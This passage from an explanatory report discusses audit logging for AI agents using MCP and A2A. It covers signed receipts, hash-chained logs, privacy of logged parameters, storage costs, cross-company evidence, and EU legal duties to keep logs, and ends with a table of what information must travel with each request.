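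If someone deletes or edits record 2, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in record 3. But someone who controls both the log and the signing key could rebuild the chain from record 2 onwards or remove the newest records. To prevent this, the operator can regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control.

Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* applies similar methods to A2A messages. Its checking program reports an error if a conversation has no receipts or if someone has altered one. Each receipt contains the public key needed to check its signature but does not establish whose key it is. An investigator has to learn that from a source the signer does not control, such as a certificate.

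An operator can install such tools without waiting for MCP or A2A to change. But the receipts prove only what passed through that operator's own software, not what happened inside the server or whether a person asked for the action.

### Privacy, secrets and storage

A detailed audit log is a privacy risk. The record of the restaurant deposit shows where the user will be on Friday, and a year of such records would describe much of the user's life. A2A's guidance for developers is to avoid exchanging sensitive information unnecessarily. Operators can also record an identifier instead of a name, restrict who may look up the person behind it, and delete old records on a fixed schedule.

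Advice on logging the parameters of tool calls conflicts to some extent. The NSA recommends logging the exact parameters of every call, while the software company Red Hat recommends removing sensitive information from them. Exact parameters make it easier to reconstruct a mistake, but anyone with access to the log could then read a password passed as a parameter. Tool designers can avoid most of this conflict by keeping credentials out of parameters.

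The NSA suggests storing fingerprints of results where feasible. A fingerprint can confirm that a document is the one the tool returned, but nobody can recover a lost document from it. It also does little to keep short values private. Someone who has the fingerprint of a payment amount can calculate the fingerprints of likely amounts until one matches, unless the operator mixed in a secret random number.

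Storage is a smaller problem. A service that records a million tool calls a day at 2,000 bytes each would store 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year. Quantum-resistant signatures of up to 4,627 bytes each could add 4.6 gigabytes a day, which is still modest for a service of that size.

MCP developers are also discussing "interceptors", programs that would apply the same rules for logging and for removing personal data across all of a company's servers. The proposal dates from November 2025 and was still a draft when WorkOS described it.

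### Records held by different companies

When an assistant, a booking agent and a payment service belong to three companies, each company normally keeps its own log. If something goes wrong, the company at fault may have deleted the record of its mistake or may refuse to hand it over. To avoid this, the payment service can sign a receipt and return it to the booking agent, which passes a copy to the assistant. All three companies then hold the same evidence and don't have to trust each other's logs.

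*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) proposes another possibility, a neutral auditor that checks mathematical proofs about MCP messages without seeing their contents. The proofs cover how much text a model processed, which matters for billing, and whether its output is authentic. Jing and Qi report that verification accounts for less than 4.14% of total communication overhead. This could settle a billing dispute without exposing private messages, but someone investigating a wrong payment would still need to know what the agent asked for and who approved it.

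### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An AI system used as a safety component in a public water supply can count as high-risk, while a restaurant assistant generally would not. The Act does not require signatures or a common format that would link the logs of different companies.

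The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products, where relevant, to record security-related activity such as access to data, but users must be able to opt out. Data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal information. A company therefore needs a reason for each field it records and a date for deleting it.

### What must travel with the request

| Information | Can one operator add it alone? | What the protocol needs |
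|---|---|---|
| Requester and agent | No. The receiver can only record identities that reach it | Both identities in a token that the receiver can verify |
| Approval | No. The payment service does not see the user's screen | A reference to the approval, signed by whoever collected it and tied to the exact action |
| Trace number | Only within its own systems | A duty to pass the number on |
| Signature on the request | The sender can sign, but the receiver must know how to check it | A common format and a way to find the public key |
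| Tool version | Partly. A client can store a fingerprint of the tool's description | A version number from the server that changes when the tool does |
| Arguments, result and time | Yes, for the messages it handles | Nothing new |
| Chained records, outside copies and deletion dates | Yes | Nothing new |

The first three rows are the most urgent, because nobody can reliably add a missing requester or approval to an old log. The maintainers could require this information only for tools that spend money, change data or control equipment. Signatures on individual requests could start with payments, where disputes between companies are likely and a user's signed mandate already provides a model. Operators can already log arguments and results and store a copy on another machine, which could have preserved the controllers' logs at the Polish heating plant.
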